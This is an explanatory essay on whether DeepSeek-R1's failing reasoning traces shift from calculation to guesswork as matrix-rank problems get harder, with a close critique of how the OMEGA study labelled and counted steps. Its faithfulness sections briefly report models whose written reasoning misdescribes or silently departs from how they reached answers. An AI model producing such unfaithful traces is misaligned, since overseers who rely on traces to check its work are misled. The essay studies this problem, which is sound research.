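# Do the Reasoning Traces of Failing AI Models Show Calculation or Guesswork as Problems Get Harder?

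## What would it mean for a trace to show calculation or guesswork?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out a long working, called its chain of thought or trace, before it gives its answer. An ordinary language model may also show a few steps, but Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) point out in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* that it often follows a single approach and cannot go back if that approach fails. A reasoning model tries an approach, checks it, and may switch to another before it answers. OpenAI's o1 brought the design to wide attention in 2024, and by late 2026 it is standard for hard problems. OpenAI's current documentation, for example, describes models that use internal reasoning tokens (tokens are the word fragments a model reads and writes) before they respond.

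When a reasoning model gets a problem wrong, the trace is the natural place to look for the reason. In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) split the failing traces of DeepSeek-R1, an openly released Chinese reasoning model, into steps and had each step labelled as conjecture, computation or other. They concluded that the model guesses more and calculates less as problems get harder. This conclusion is about how the model works, but the evidence for it is what the model wrote. How closely the two match depends partly on how traces are produced.

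### How a model comes to write a trace

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) gives the fullest public account, describing the training of a precursor called R1-Zero. The developers started with a plain language model and used a template to instruct it to put its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another. The model produced 16 attempts at each training question. A program scored each attempt, giving equal weight to whether the final answer was correct and whether the layout followed the template. The score did not depend on whether the reasoning was sound. Training then made attempts that scored above the average for that question more likely and the others less likely.

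During this training the traces grew much longer, and accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model also began to write "wait" and go back over earlier steps without being explicitly taught to. DeepSeek-R1 went through further stages, including training on example traces in a conversational style, some of which human annotators had corrected, and a reward for keeping to one language. Marjanović and colleagues therefore warn that the human-sounding patterns in its traces may owe a good deal to how the training data was selected. Training favoured these traces because they tended to come before right answers, and partly because people find them readable. A trace could still be an accurate record of what happened inside the model, but neither pressure ensures that it is.

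A typical trace restates the problem, breaks it into parts, reaches an interim answer and then revisits it. Marjanović and colleagues give an example in which DeepSeek-R1 works out how many bolts of fibre a robe needs if it takes 2 blue bolts and half that much white. It gets 3 almost at once, then checks several more times whether "half that much" could mean something else, and ends with 3.

### What a grader of final answers misses

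Most benchmarks score only the final answer. A small problem shows how much this leaves out. The rank of a matrix, which is a rectangular array of numbers, is its number of independent rows: the size of the largest set of rows in which no row is a sum of multiples of the others. Gaussian elimination finds it by subtracting multiples of one row from another. These subtractions leave the rank unchanged and turn redundant rows into zeros. Take the rows (1, 2, 3), (2, 4, 6) and (1, 1, 1):

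- Row 2 minus twice row 1 is (2, 4, 6) − (2, 4, 6) = (0, 0, 0).
- Row 3 minus row 1 is (1, 1, 1) − (1, 2, 3) = (0, −1, −2).

Two rows survive, (1, 2, 3) and (0, −1, −2), and neither is a multiple of the other. The rank is 2.

Suppose a model answers 3. It may have made an arithmetic slip, computing 4 − 2 × 2 as 1, so that row 2 became (0, 1, 0) and the remaining steps, done correctly, led to 3. It may have eliminated correctly but then counted the row of zeros. It may have reached 2 and then changed its answer. Or it may have written 3 because there were three rows. The grader gives all four the same mark, but a calculator would fix only the first. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) argues that quite different processes can produce the same answer, so accuracy gives little help in finding out what went wrong.

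A model can also reach a right answer through faulty reasoning. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 solutions that three frontier models wrote to 79 hard physics questions, and labelled the final answer and the reasoning separately. They found that 130 solutions had a right answer and error-free reasoning, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 had a right answer but a mistake in the reasoning. Those 24 make up about one in six of the right answers. This can happen when a model has memorised the answer, makes a lucky guess, or makes an error that cancels out. The labels for these 24 are also the least certain, since the lead author had to settle 16 of them.

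### Four questions about one trace

Reading the trace should distinguish calculation from guesswork better than grading the answer does, but a reader may be asking any of four questions: what the text shows, whether the answer follows from the work shown, whether the written steps caused the answer, and whether the text matches the process inside the model.

A reader can see from the text alone that one line of a trace subtracts a row and another offers an opinion about the answer. Sun and colleagues' labels record only this. A trace can display plenty of calculation and still reach an answer that does not follow from it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that calculates the hypotenuse of a right triangle as 16, when it should be 13, and later adds "the hypotenuse length of 13" to the other two sides without mentioning the change.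 Following the written steps literally would give a different perimeter.

A competent reader can use logic and arithmetic to check whether the answer follows from the written steps, without access to the model. The reader has to start from the answer and work backwards through the steps that support it, because a mistake elsewhere in the trace may not affect the answer. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) mapped which steps draw on which in 1,260 traces, and found that in reasoning models only 14.4% of erroneous steps fed into a wrong final answer. Another 79.6% did not connect to any final answer, often because the model had abandoned that line of work. (A language model judged which steps were erroneous, so its mistakes affect these percentages.) Even when the answer follows from the written steps, they may not have produced it. A model that has memorised the perimeter of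 the triangle with sides 5, 12 and 13 could write out Pythagoras's theorem correctly, but it would have answered 30 anyway.

Showing that a step in the trace caused the answer requires an experiment. Nwadike and colleagues propose changing a step that ought to matter and checking whether the answer changes too. Barez and colleagues add that the conclusion must depend on the reasoning and not on something left out of it. They imagine a prompt that contains the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm". A model might copy the line and answer 32 without mentioning where the number came from, so its trace would show an addition that the model did not perform. The logical links between steps can also differ from the causal ones. When Lee and colleagues compared their map of logical links with a measure of how strongly each step influenced later ones, the measure predicted the links no better than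 picking the nearest steps did.

A step in a trace can affect the final answer and still misdescribe how the model arrived at that step. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying digits from column to column. According to Barez and colleagues, its internal activity also included something closer to a lookup table for sums of numbers near 36 and near 60. If a longer trace contained that description and went on to use the 95, the written 95 would help to cause the final answer even though the description of carrying was false. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises the position of Levy and colleagues, who suggest treating a trace as an "externalized computational state", something like scratch paper, instead of a message to a reader.

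Researchers use "faithfulness" to mean the degree to which a trace matches the process that produced the answer. Anthropic has asked whether the written steps are the actual ones or "a plausible argument for a foregone conclusion". For Barez and colleagues, a trace need only identify the causally important factors and relate them correctly; it can leave out the rest. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) cautions that a model that uses its trace may also rely on processes it never writes down, so proof that the trace is used does not establish that it meets even this standard.

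Researchers disagree over whether a faithful trace must also be sound. Barez and colleagues include soundness among their criteria, while conceding that a model can reason incorrectly. Nwadike and colleagues treat faithfulness and soundness separately. For failing traces, this seems the only workable choice, because otherwise an exact record of a bungled elimination would count as unfaithful. A trace that reads "three rows, so I'll say 3" might be entirely faithful, because it may describe exactly what happened even though the answer does not follow.

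### Guess, conjecture and computation

Sun and colleagues label a single step as a conjecture if it is a speculative statement about the final answer, and as a computation if it is an explicit algebraic or numeric operation. A guess, by contrast, is an answer that the work before it does not support, whether or not it is right.

The three rows above show why the difference matters. A good student will notice that (2, 4, 6) is double (1, 2, 3), which excludes rank 3, and write the conjecture "the rank is probably 2". The student then checks that (1, 1, 1) is not a multiple of (1, 2, 3), which excludes rank 1. This proves the answer with less arithmetic than elimination. Another student who writes "probably 2" and stops has only guessed, even though the answer is correct.

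Conjecture is an ordinary part of mathematical work. Marjanović and colleagues, drawing on George Pólya and later students of problem solving, include a quick first answer by rule of thumb among the usual stages of human reasoning, although they rarely saw DeepSeek-R1 begin with one. Proof by contradiction starts from a statement that the writer expects to be false. Lee and colleagues counted 161 instances of this pattern in their traces and 2,514 in which the model worked through possible cases one at a time. Together these made up 41.9% of the steps they marked as assumptions. In the pilot study by Yeadon and colleagues, annotators disagreed most about exploratory reasoning. They agreed that proposing an approach, testing it and dropping it is not an error, provided that the model asserts nothing false along the way.

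A trace made up almost entirely of computation can also end in a guess. It might contain twenty correct row operations, stop before the last few rows, and still give a rank. Counting step labels therefore measures the mix of steps, not the number of guesses. Sun and colleagues treat the two as the same when they call a growing share of conjecture "guesswork". That reading holds only if the conjectures went unchecked and the answers depended on them.

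### Raising the difficulty while keeping the method

Studying how traces change with difficulty requires problems that get harder in a controlled way. OMEGA uses 40 problem generators, programs that put new numbers into a fixed form of question and compute the correct answer. Each generator has a complexity measure, a whole number that grows with the program's settings, and Sun and colleagues divide its range into difficulty levels. For matrix rank, the measure is the size of the matrix, and levels 1 to 5 correspond to 3, 4, 6, 7 and 9 rows.

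Gaussian elimination works at all these sizes, but larger matrices take more steps. A square matrix with *n* rows needs at most *n*(*n* − 1)/2 row subtractions, which is 3 for three rows and 36 for nine. As the matrix grows, each subtraction also involves longer rows and often more awkward fractions. Sun and colleagues chose matrix rank for their analysis of traces because the path to the solution is "mostly deterministic" and the intermediate results are easy to check.

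How much a solver can see by inspection does change. One of the sample problems has the rows (5, −14, 6, −1), (−2, −1, 5, −4), (10, −10, −6, 10) and (−19, 1, 3, −31). The rank is 3, because the fourth row equals 13 times the first, minus 33 times the second, minus 15 times the third. Hardly anyone would notice that by looking, but a solver using elimination would find it routinely.

On a mixed benchmark, harder questions usually differ from easier ones in topic and method too, so a trace with less arithmetic might only mean that the question was about geometry. Using a single generator rules out this explanation and makes the shares of conjecture and computation comparable across levels. As a rough expectation, the computation share should stay level or rise if a solver carries elimination through to the end, because it would restate the problem once and then write more row operations as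 the matrix grew. However, the generator fixes only the problem, so the model can still look for visible multiples, try determinants or stop early. A habit of looking for shortcuts that works on three rows could produce many untested conjectures on nine.

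## How are the steps of a trace labelled?

A figure such as "37.5% of this trace is computation" depends on how the trace is split into steps and what the labeller counts as computation. Sun and colleagues split their traces using a punctuation rule and had a language model label each step. They published the full prompt, so readers can apply the procedure to a small example by hand and see how much the percentages change with these choices.

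### From wrong answers to percentages

Sun and colleagues sent the steps of DeepSeek-R1's failing matrix-rank traces to o4-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI. Each request contained the problem, its correct answer and one step. o4-mini had to return one of the three labels with a brief reason. If it chose computation, it also had to do the calculation itself and report whether the step's result was correct.

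The prompt defines conjecture and computation in nearly the same way as the main text, and everything else, including explanation, set-up and conclusions, counts as other. It gives examples only for conjecture. One is "Alternatively, maybe the matrix is singular", meaning that its rows are not all independent, so its rank is lower than its number of rows. Another proposes checking whether the determinant is zero. The determinant is a number calculated from the entries of a square matrix, and it is zero exactly when the matrix is singular. The last example suggests that the problem may come from a source where the answer is 14.

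Sun and colleagues then calculated the share of tokens under each label and compared the shares across difficulty levels. Counting tokens instead of steps gives long steps more weight. Row subtractions get longer as the matrix grows, so this choice should raise computation's share at the higher levels. That makes the fall they found in computation's share harder to attribute to the unit of counting.

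### Labelling one trace by hand

The table below shows an invented trace for the earlier matrix with rows (1, 2, 3), (2, 4, 6) and (1, 1, 1). The matrix has rank 2, but the trace ends with the answer 3. The token counts are also invented, and the labels are the ones that Sun and colleagues' prompt would most likely produce.

| Step | Text | Tokens | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I need to find the rank of this matrix. | 10 | other |
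| 2 | Row 3 minus row 1 gives (0, −1, −2). | 14 | computation |
| 3 | Subtracting row 1 from row 2 gives (1, 2, 3). | 16 | computation |
| 4 | Wait, let's check if the determinant is zero. | 12 | conjecture |
| 5 | Alternatively, maybe it has full rank, since all three rows look different. | 18 | conjecture |
| 6 | So the rank of the matrix is 3. | 10 | other |

Both calculations are correct. In step 3, subtracting row 1 from row 2 leaves another copy of row 1, so row 2 is twice row 1 and the rank cannot be 3. The model does not draw this conclusion. It proposes a determinant check, does not carry it out, and answers that the matrix has full rank, which here means 3.

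The two computations take up 14 + 16 = 30 of the 80 tokens, and the two conjectures take up 12 + 18 = 30, so each type accounts for 37.5% of the trace. The remaining 25% is labelled "other".

### Where a step ends

Sun and colleagues give two different rules for cutting a trace into steps. In their main text, a step ends at every line break, but in the appendix that contains the prompt, it ends at a full stop followed by a line break. The two rules give the same steps if every line ends in a full stop, but many lines in mathematical working don't, such as equations, rows of matrices, and sentences that end in a colon. Under the appendix's rule, such a line belongs to the same step as the text below it, up to the next line that ends in a full stop.

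If the model had left out the full stop after step 3, cutting at every line break would still give six steps, but the appendix's rule would merge steps 3 and 4 into one step of 28 tokens. That step would need a single label from o4-mini, even though it is part calculation and part proposal. The trace would be 52.5% computation and 22.5% conjecture if the label were computation, or 17.5% computation and 57.5% conjecture if it were conjecture.

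A real trace is thousands of tokens long, so many of these accidents should cancel out, but some may not. Larger matrices take more lines to write, and lines of numbers seldom end in full stops, so the pieces could become longer and more mixed as the problems get harder. Relabelling the same traces under both rules would show whether this matters.

In *TRACES*, a method for stopping a reasoning model once it seems to have its answer, Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues (2026) reviewed earlier work and found no agreed definition of a step. Some researchers divide traces by token, sentence or paragraph, some tell the model to write special markers between steps, and some ask a model to divide the trace. Belkhiter and colleagues divided traces at paragraph breaks, because a step in a mathematical argument often takes several sentences. In *Thought Anchors*, a study of which parts of a trace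 matter most to the answer, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) preferred single sentences, because a paragraph is more likely to combine different steps. For measuring the share of steps with each label, combining different steps seems a more serious problem than splitting one step, because it distorts the shares of two labels.

### What the conjecture label covers

Step 4 of the invented trace proposes a useful calculation but makes no claim about the answer. The determinant is 1 × (4 − 6) − 2 × (2 − 6) + 3 × (2 − 4) = −2 + 8 − 6 = 0, which rules out rank 3, so a model that did the calculation would have avoided this wrong answer. Step 5 makes a claim about the answer on poor evidence, since rows can look different without being independent. Sun and colleagues' prompt classes both steps as conjecture, even though it defines conjecture as a hypothesis about the final answer.

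If a labeller changes step 4 from "conjecture" to "other", conjecture falls from 37.5% to 22.5% of the trace, other rises from 25% to 40%, and computation stays at 37.5%.

The change is large because the trace is short. In a long trace, the effect depends on how common such proposals are, and whether they become more common as the problems get harder. A labelling mistake that grows with difficulty could produce a slope in the conjecture line by itself, while one that affects every difficulty level equally would only move the whole line up or down. Suppose that on a harder problem the model writes the same six steps but proposes the determinant check three times instead of once, which makes the trace 104 tokens long. By Sun and colleagues' labels, conjecture rises from 37.5% to 52% and computation falls from 37.5% to 29%, which looks like a move from calculation to guesswork. But the only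 guess about the answer is still the 18 tokens of step 5, and their share falls from 22.5% to 17%.

The conjecture label does not record whether the model did the check it proposed. Step 4 of the invented trace would still count as a conjecture if the next line had worked out the determinant. One could defend the label here because the model keeps proposing checks and never does them, which avoids the work much as guessing does.

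The label can also miss a guess. In step 6 the model gives an answer that its work does not support, but the prompt counts conclusions as "other". A trace that restated the problem and then gave the answer "The rank is 3" would have no steps labelled as conjecture.

Computation is a clearer category than the other two, and its share doesn't change if the determinant check moves between them. Sun and colleagues' finding that the model calculates less is therefore easier to accept from these labels than their finding that it guesses more. Still, the boundary is not perfectly sharp, since noticing that (2, 4, 6) is double (1, 2, 3) takes some arithmetic, but a labeller could reasonably call the remark an explanation. Someone who solved the whole problem by inspection might then seem to have calculated very little.

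### What the labeller knows

o4-mini saw the correct answer but none of the steps around the one it was labelling, and either fact could change a label. Read alone, "So the rank of the matrix is 3" might be the result of a completed elimination, a passing guess, or an earlier result that the model is about to reject. The lack of context also limits the arithmetic check, because after a few row operations the rows in a step are no longer the rows in the problem.

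Other labellers have seen more of the trace. Bogdan and colleagues gave theirs, GPT-4o, the whole trace. *Learning to Stop without Learning to Stop* (2026), which reports token shares as Sun and colleagues do, describes a classifier that reads each sentence together with the one before it. One advantage of labelling steps in isolation is that the labeller cannot see a later error and let it influence the labels of earlier steps. Giving the labeller the correct answer reduces this advantage.

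Every trace in the study ended in a wrong answer, so the model's statement of its final answer always conflicts with the answer in o4-mini's prompt. Because of this conflict, o4-mini might call the statement a conjecture when it would otherwise have called it a conclusion. Experiments by Yeadon and colleagues suggest that this concern is realistic. They asked seven language models whether solutions to physics problems contained an error, and changed only the answer that the prompt described as known to be correct. When they replaced the true answer with the faulty solution's own wrong one, the share of faulty solutions that the models flagged fell by 66 percentage points. When they gave a false answer alongside correct solutions, the share flagged rose by 58 points, and in 82.9% of the newly flagged cases the models placed the supposed error in an intermediate step.

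Those models were looking for errors. Deciding whether a line is calculation or speculation should depend less on the right answer, so seeing the answer may well influence o4-mini less. Running Sun and colleagues' prompt again without the answer would measure that influence. Leaving the answer out would not make most of the labelling harder, since a labeller can recognise a row subtraction without knowing that the rank is 2.

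### Would people give the same labels?

Sun and colleagues do not report comparing o4-mini's labels with human ones, either where they present their result or where they give the prompt. Studies that did compare labellers give some idea of what such a comparison might show.

In Yeadon and colleagues' pilot study, six annotators independently read 18 solutions to physics questions. Any two of them agreed 93.0% of the time on whether the final answer was correct and 85.9% of the time on whether the solution contained an error. They agreed only 43.4% of the time on which step contained the first error, or 64.3% if a neighbouring step counts as a match. Finding the first error takes knowledge of physics and a close reading of everything before it, whereas telling a calculation from a speculation mostly takes a careful reading of one line. The 43.4% therefore doesn't measure how reliable Sun and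 colleagues' labels are. But the results show that people can agree about a solution as a whole and still disagree about its parts, so agreement has to be measured on individual steps.

High agreement can also be misleading. Yeadon and colleagues asked their annotators to rate each solution's coherence as well, but 92.2% of the ratings had the same value, and the researchers dropped the question because it told them almost nothing. Researchers often use Cohen's kappa to allow for this. It takes the agreement between two labellers, subtracts the agreement they would reach by chance, and divides by the most they could have gained over chance:

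κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two labellers each label a random 90% of steps as computation, they will agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of steps. An observed agreement of 85% would then give a kappa of only 0.17, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) provide the closest evidence on labels for types of step, in *Understanding the Thinking Process of Reasoning Models*. They wrote a detailed guidebook, trained annotators to use it, and labelled 3,087 sentences from 38 of DeepSeek-R1's solutions to questions from the SAT, an American college entrance test. They then had language models label the same sentences. GPT-4.1 matched the human labels 59.5% of the time with a short prompt and 67.6% with the guidebook. Sun and colleagues' prompt, which defines each label in about a line, is closer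 to the short prompt, although its three labels are easier to tell apart than the seven in this study.

GPT-4.1, given the guidebook and some worked examples, agreed with people 80.5% of the time (a kappa of 0.764) on the data Li and colleagues set aside for testing. Adding up their table of errors shows that it used the label for tentative ideas and guesses more often than people did (9.6% of sentences against 6.7%) and the label for carrying out a calculation or other planned step less often (17.7% against 21.8%). If o4-mini had the same bias, its labels would make Sun and colleagues' traces look more like guesswork and less like calculation than a human reader would find them. As with the determinant check, this would affect their trend only if the bias grew stronger on harder problems.

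A more capable labeller with better instructions does better. In *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-5 a guidebook, the preceding sentences and the labels it had already assigned, and asked it to justify each choice. GPT-5's labels matched the human ones for 86.3% of 7,067 sentences, with a kappa of 0.83. A language model can therefore label sentences tolerably well, but the same accuracy can't be assumed for o4-mini, which is a different model with different instructions.

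Belkhiter and colleagues compared their labeller, GPT-4o-mini, with itself and with other models, but not with people. It was fairly consistent over five runs on 1,000 steps, scoring 0.780 on a version of kappa for several labellers. Its agreement with three other language models ranged from 0.39 for Mixtral to 0.60 for GPT-4o. A labeller can be consistent and still be wrong, for example if it always counts a determinant check as a guess.

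### The same trace under richer schemes

Three labels may be too few. The scheme in the two studies by Li and colleagues is based on the work of the mathematics educator Alan Schoenfeld, who in the 1980s divided recordings of people thinking aloud as they solved problems into episodes such as reading the problem, planning and exploring. Li and colleagues give each sentence one of seven labels: Read, Analyze, Plan, Implement, Explore, Verify or Monitor. Monitor is for brief remarks such as "Hmm" or "Wait". Their follow-up study adds an eighth label, Answer.

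Bogdan and colleagues also have eight categories. Five are in the table below, and the other three are Fact Retrieval, Result Consolidation (gathering intermediate results) and Self Checking.

Belkhiter and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to suggest a name for each step in 100 traces, then merged the suggestions by hand into 13 types. Three types concern the problem and its background (Problem Re-Statement, Context Repetition, Definition Recall), and four concern the working (Formula Substitution, Symbolic Transformation, Edge Case, Pattern Recognition). The other six are Exploration, Interpretation, Self-Talk, Verification, Heuristic/Intuition and Final Conclusion.

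These are the closest fits for the invented trace:

| Step | Sun and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Bogdan and colleagues | Belkhiter and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. I need to find the rank | other | Read | Problem Setup | Problem Re-Statement |
| 2. Row 3 minus row 1 | computation | Implement | Active Computation | Formula Substitution |
| 3. Row 1 from row 2 | computation | Implement | Active Computation | Formula Substitution |
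| 4. Check the determinant | conjecture | Plan or Verify | Plan Generation | Verification |
| 5. Maybe full rank | conjecture | Explore | Uncertainty Management | Heuristic/Intuition |
| 6. So the rank is 3 | other | Answer | Final Answer Emission | Final Conclusion |

All three richer schemes separate the determinant check from the guess about full rank. They also take the final answer out of the catch-all category, so a reader can see where the model commits to an answer. However, they produce more doubtful cases. In Li and colleagues' guidebook, "let's verify" signals Verify, but that label is for judging a result, and at step 4 the model has no result to judge, so Plan seems the better choice. The boundaries of the calculation labels are also unclear. The guidebook describes Analyze as involving no concrete calculation, but its list of tricky examples puts the calculation of a line's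 slope under that label.

None of the schemes has a label only for guesses about the answer. Explore covers both "maybe the rank is 3" and "maybe we can try determinants", so the word "maybe" can decide the label whatever follows it. Uncertainty Management combines expressions of confusion with backtracking and alternative plans. Heuristic/Intuition comes nearest, but it made up less than 1.5% of the labels in *Step-Tagging Early-Stopping* (Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper with the same 13 types. Belkhiter and colleagues later tested a shorter list of six types, in which they merged Heuristic/Intuition with Verification under the name "Checking", almost the same mixture as Sun and colleagues' conjecture label.

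The amount of guessing a study finds therefore depends a lot on its labelling scheme. In the follow-up by Li and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 spent 36.4% of its tokens on Implement and 9.2% on Explore over 100 competition problems. Bogdan and colleagues labelled 20 traces from a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, and classed 32.7% of sentences as Active Computation and 14.0% as Uncertainty Management. We cannot use these percentages to confirm or contradict Sun and colleagues' shares, because the studies used different problems and included right answers as well as wrong ones.

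Bogdan and colleagues' prompt also asked GPT-4o to list, for each sentence, the earlier sentences whose results or ideas it used. These links bear more directly on guessing than the labels do. In the invented trace, step 6 uses step 5, and step 5 uses only the look of the original rows. Neither uses the subtractions in steps 2 and 3, so following the links back from the answer would show that no calculation supports it. However, the prompt also tells GPT-4o to make sure that a path leads from earlier sentences to the final answer, which might lead it to add a link that the trace does not contain.

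## How did the mix of guessing and calculating change with difficulty?

On the easiest matrix-rank problems, about 65% of the text in DeepSeek-R1's failing traces was computation. At the highest difficulty level, that share was below 40%, and the share of conjecture had risen correspondingly. Sun and colleagues interpreted this as evidence that the model tends to avoid tedious calculation. However, the share of computation could have fallen for other reasons, and their sample contains only wrong answers.

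### Where the traces came from

Sun and colleagues built OMEGA mainly to test whether skills a model learns on easy problems carry over to harder or less familiar ones. Its 40 problem generators cover arithmetic, algebra, combinatorics, number theory, geometry and logic puzzles. Besides training small models on these problems, the researchers tested four reasoning models from early 2025: DeepSeek-R1, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini. Each model attempted 100 problems per difficulty level, and only answers that exactly matched the correct one counted as right. Accuracy started near 100% and fell towards zero as the problems got harder.

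Sun and colleagues measured the accuracy of all four models but analyzed only DeepSeek-R1's traces. They could not read the traces of o3-mini and o4-mini because OpenAI hides its models' reasoning. They do not explain why they left out Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

### From 65% to below 40%

The paper's text gives percentages only for computation, and only for levels 1 and 7. It describes a rise in conjecture but doesn't quantify it. Sun and colleagues also report that the computation steps were more often correct at the higher levels, so they doubted that arithmetic errors fully explained the wrong answers.

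The size of the level 7 matrices is unclear. The graph of these results runs from level 1 to level 7, but Sun and colleagues' table defining the levels stops at level 5, where the matrices have nine rows. Matrices at levels 6 and 7 are presumably larger. The definitions for problems about distributing letters among boxes also stop at level 5, with 12 letters, but the paper includes a level 6 example with 14. It includes no level 6 or 7 example for matrix rank.

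A second discrepancy affects the result itself. In the text, Sun and colleagues describe computation's share as a fraction of tokens, but in the graph's legend they define it as computation steps divided by all steps. The legend may be loosely worded. But if they did count steps, a long row subtraction would count the same as a short step, and the share could fall simply because the steps got longer. Suppose that on a small matrix 6 out of 10 steps are computations and every step is 15 tokens long. Computation is then 60% of the trace by either measure. On a large matrix, suppose only 4 out of 10 steps are computations, but each is 45 tokens long because the rows are longer, while the other steps are still 15 tokens long. Computation is now 40% of the steps and 67% of the tokens.

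The appendix's rule for ending a step could produce this pattern, because it can merge several lines of numbers into one step. This explanation doesn't work if the shares are of tokens, as stated in the text. Anyone with the labelled traces could check by calculating the shares by both steps and tokens.

The paper also gives no error bars and does not report the number of failing traces at each level. This matters most at level 1, where a model that is nearly always right leaves few failures to study. If DeepSeek-R1 solved 95 of 100 three-row problems, the figure of 65% would come from five traces. Suppose the share of computation varies between traces with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The average of five traces would then have a standard error of 20/√5, or about 9 points, compared with about 2 points for 95 traces. A fall of 25 points would still be unlikely to come from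 chance alone, especially if the levels in between follow the same trend, but the true fall could easily be 10 points larger or smaller.

### The "reluctance" reading

Sun and colleagues first explained the fall in accuracy by noting that harder problems need longer calculations, which give more opportunities for mistakes. They also concluded from the labels that language models prefer heuristics, or rules of thumb, to direct computation, and they wrote of the model's "reluctance to invest reasoning budget in systematic calculation". If they are right, better arithmetic alone would not fix the problem, and developers would also need to steer models towards calculating.

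They state this conclusion more cautiously when they present the result than in the introduction. With the result, they say that the loss of accuracy may come from reluctance as well as from accumulating numerical mistakes. In the introduction, they say that it can stem from reluctance "rather than from arithmetic errors", and they write about models in general, although they labelled only one model's traces.

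Reluctance is also a stronger claim than a change in the mix of steps, because it implies that the model could have kept calculating but did something else. The mix would be the same if the model had tried to calculate, got stuck, and then speculated. The shares do not show the order of the steps, so they cannot distinguish the two cases.

Looking for a shortcut is not always a fault. Another part of OMEGA asks for the rank of a square matrix whose entries alternate between 1 and 0 like the colours of a chessboard. Elimination would work, but it is quicker to notice that the matrix has only two different rows, (1, 0, 1, …) and (0, 1, 0, …), so its rank is 2 however large it is. Sun and colleagues use this problem to test whether a model can drop a familiar method for a better one. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model, scored 70% on the matrix-rank version of this test before it was trained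 on ordinary rank problems, and 30 percentage points lower afterwards.

A model that looks for a pattern in a nine-row matrix is therefore using an approach that works on other OMEGA problems. It goes wrong if it finds no pattern and still doesn't use elimination.

### Longer traces and abandoned answers

Sun and colleagues also studied DeepSeek-R1's traces for both right and wrong answers on six kinds of problem. When the model succeeded, it often found the answer fairly early and then kept checking it, for up to 3,000 more tokens in algebra. Its wrong answers used more tokens than its right ones at every difficulty level. Traces got longer as problems got harder, but for some tasks they got shorter again at the highest levels. Sun and colleagues believe the model abandons systematic reasoning when a problem becomes intractable.

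Sun and colleagues found two common patterns among the wrong answers. In about 38% of the wrong answers at level 1, the model had reached the right answer and then switched to a wrong one, and they report similar trends at higher levels. In the other pattern, which they call a reasoning spiral, the model went from one flawed approach to another without reaching the right answer. In their announcement of the benchmark, they add that some spirals used more than 10,000 tokens, and they apply the 38% figure to wrong answers in general, not only those at level 1.

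The changed answers don't fit easily with the idea that the model fails because it calculates too little, since it may have calculated the right answer before abandoning it. However, it may instead have reached the right answer by conjecture. This is a particular concern for matrix rank, because a trace that lists 2 and 3 as possible ranks of a three-row matrix has a good chance of including the right number. Sun and colleagues do not give the 38% separately for matrix rank. They also publish no prompt or rule for deciding when a trace had "reached" an answer, although they do for labelling steps.

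Computation's share could also have fallen because the models added more second thoughts. If a trace has 4,000 tokens and 2,600 of them are computation, the share is 65%. If the model writes the same mix of 4,000 tokens on a harder problem, then adds 3,000 tokens of doubts and alternative answers, the share drops to 37% with no change in the amount of computation. This is a realistic possibility because Sun and colleagues found that failing traces are long and full of revisions.

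### A smaller share of a longer trace

What Sun and colleagues call a "shrinking calculation budget" is a fall in computation's share of the trace, and the amount of computation can still rise. For example, if computation falls from 65% to 38% of a trace while the trace grows from a hypothetical 4,000 tokens to 10,000, the amount of computation rises from 2,600 to 3,800 tokens. With these shares, the amount falls only if the harder traces are less than about 1.7 (65/38) times as long as the easier ones.

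The text does not give the lengths of the matrix-rank traces. If matrix rank was among the tasks whose traces became shorter at the highest levels, the amount of computation may well have fallen too. Sun and colleagues also do not say whether they calculated the shares for each trace and averaged them, or pooled all the text at each level. If they pooled it, one spiral of 10,000 tokens would count for more than several short traces.

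Even the amount of calculation in a trace means little unless we know how much the problem needs. Elimination on a three-row square matrix takes up to 4 + 1 = 5 entry calculations, because clearing the first column leaves 2 new entries to work out in each of 2 rows, and clearing the second leaves 1 more. For nine rows, the total is 8² + 7² + … + 1² = 204. At 15 tokens per calculation, the small matrix needs about 75 tokens and the large one about 3,060.

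In the invented example, the model would have written about 35 times as much computation as the small matrix required, but only about 1.2 times as much as the large one required. This drop relative to the work needed gives some support to Sun and colleagues' reading. But 3,800 tokens would be enough either for one complete elimination, if the numbers stayed simple and the model did not repeat itself, or for several that it started and abandoned.

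A count of computation tokens doesn't distinguish between these two very different cases. The number of columns the model had cleared before it answered would be more informative. If it had cleared them all, a wrong rank would have to come from a calculation mistake or a later revision. A model that had cleared only three of nine columns would usually have little basis for its answer, however much arithmetic it had written.

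### What the right answers might show

Because Sun and colleagues labelled only the steps of failing traces, they cannot say whether the model also calculates less when it succeeds. They also cannot tell from these labels how unusual the failures are. The model nearly always succeeds at level 1 and usually fails at the highest levels.

An experiment on the letter-distribution problems suggests that failures on easy and hard problems can differ in kind. Sun and colleagues allowed models up to 32 attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. On the easier problems the success rate approached 100%, so most failures were on problems the model could solve on another try. At level 6 the success rate was zero. If matrix rank behaves similarly, failing traces at level 1 show occasional lapses, while those at level 7 show how the model ordinarily behaves on problems it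 cannot solve.

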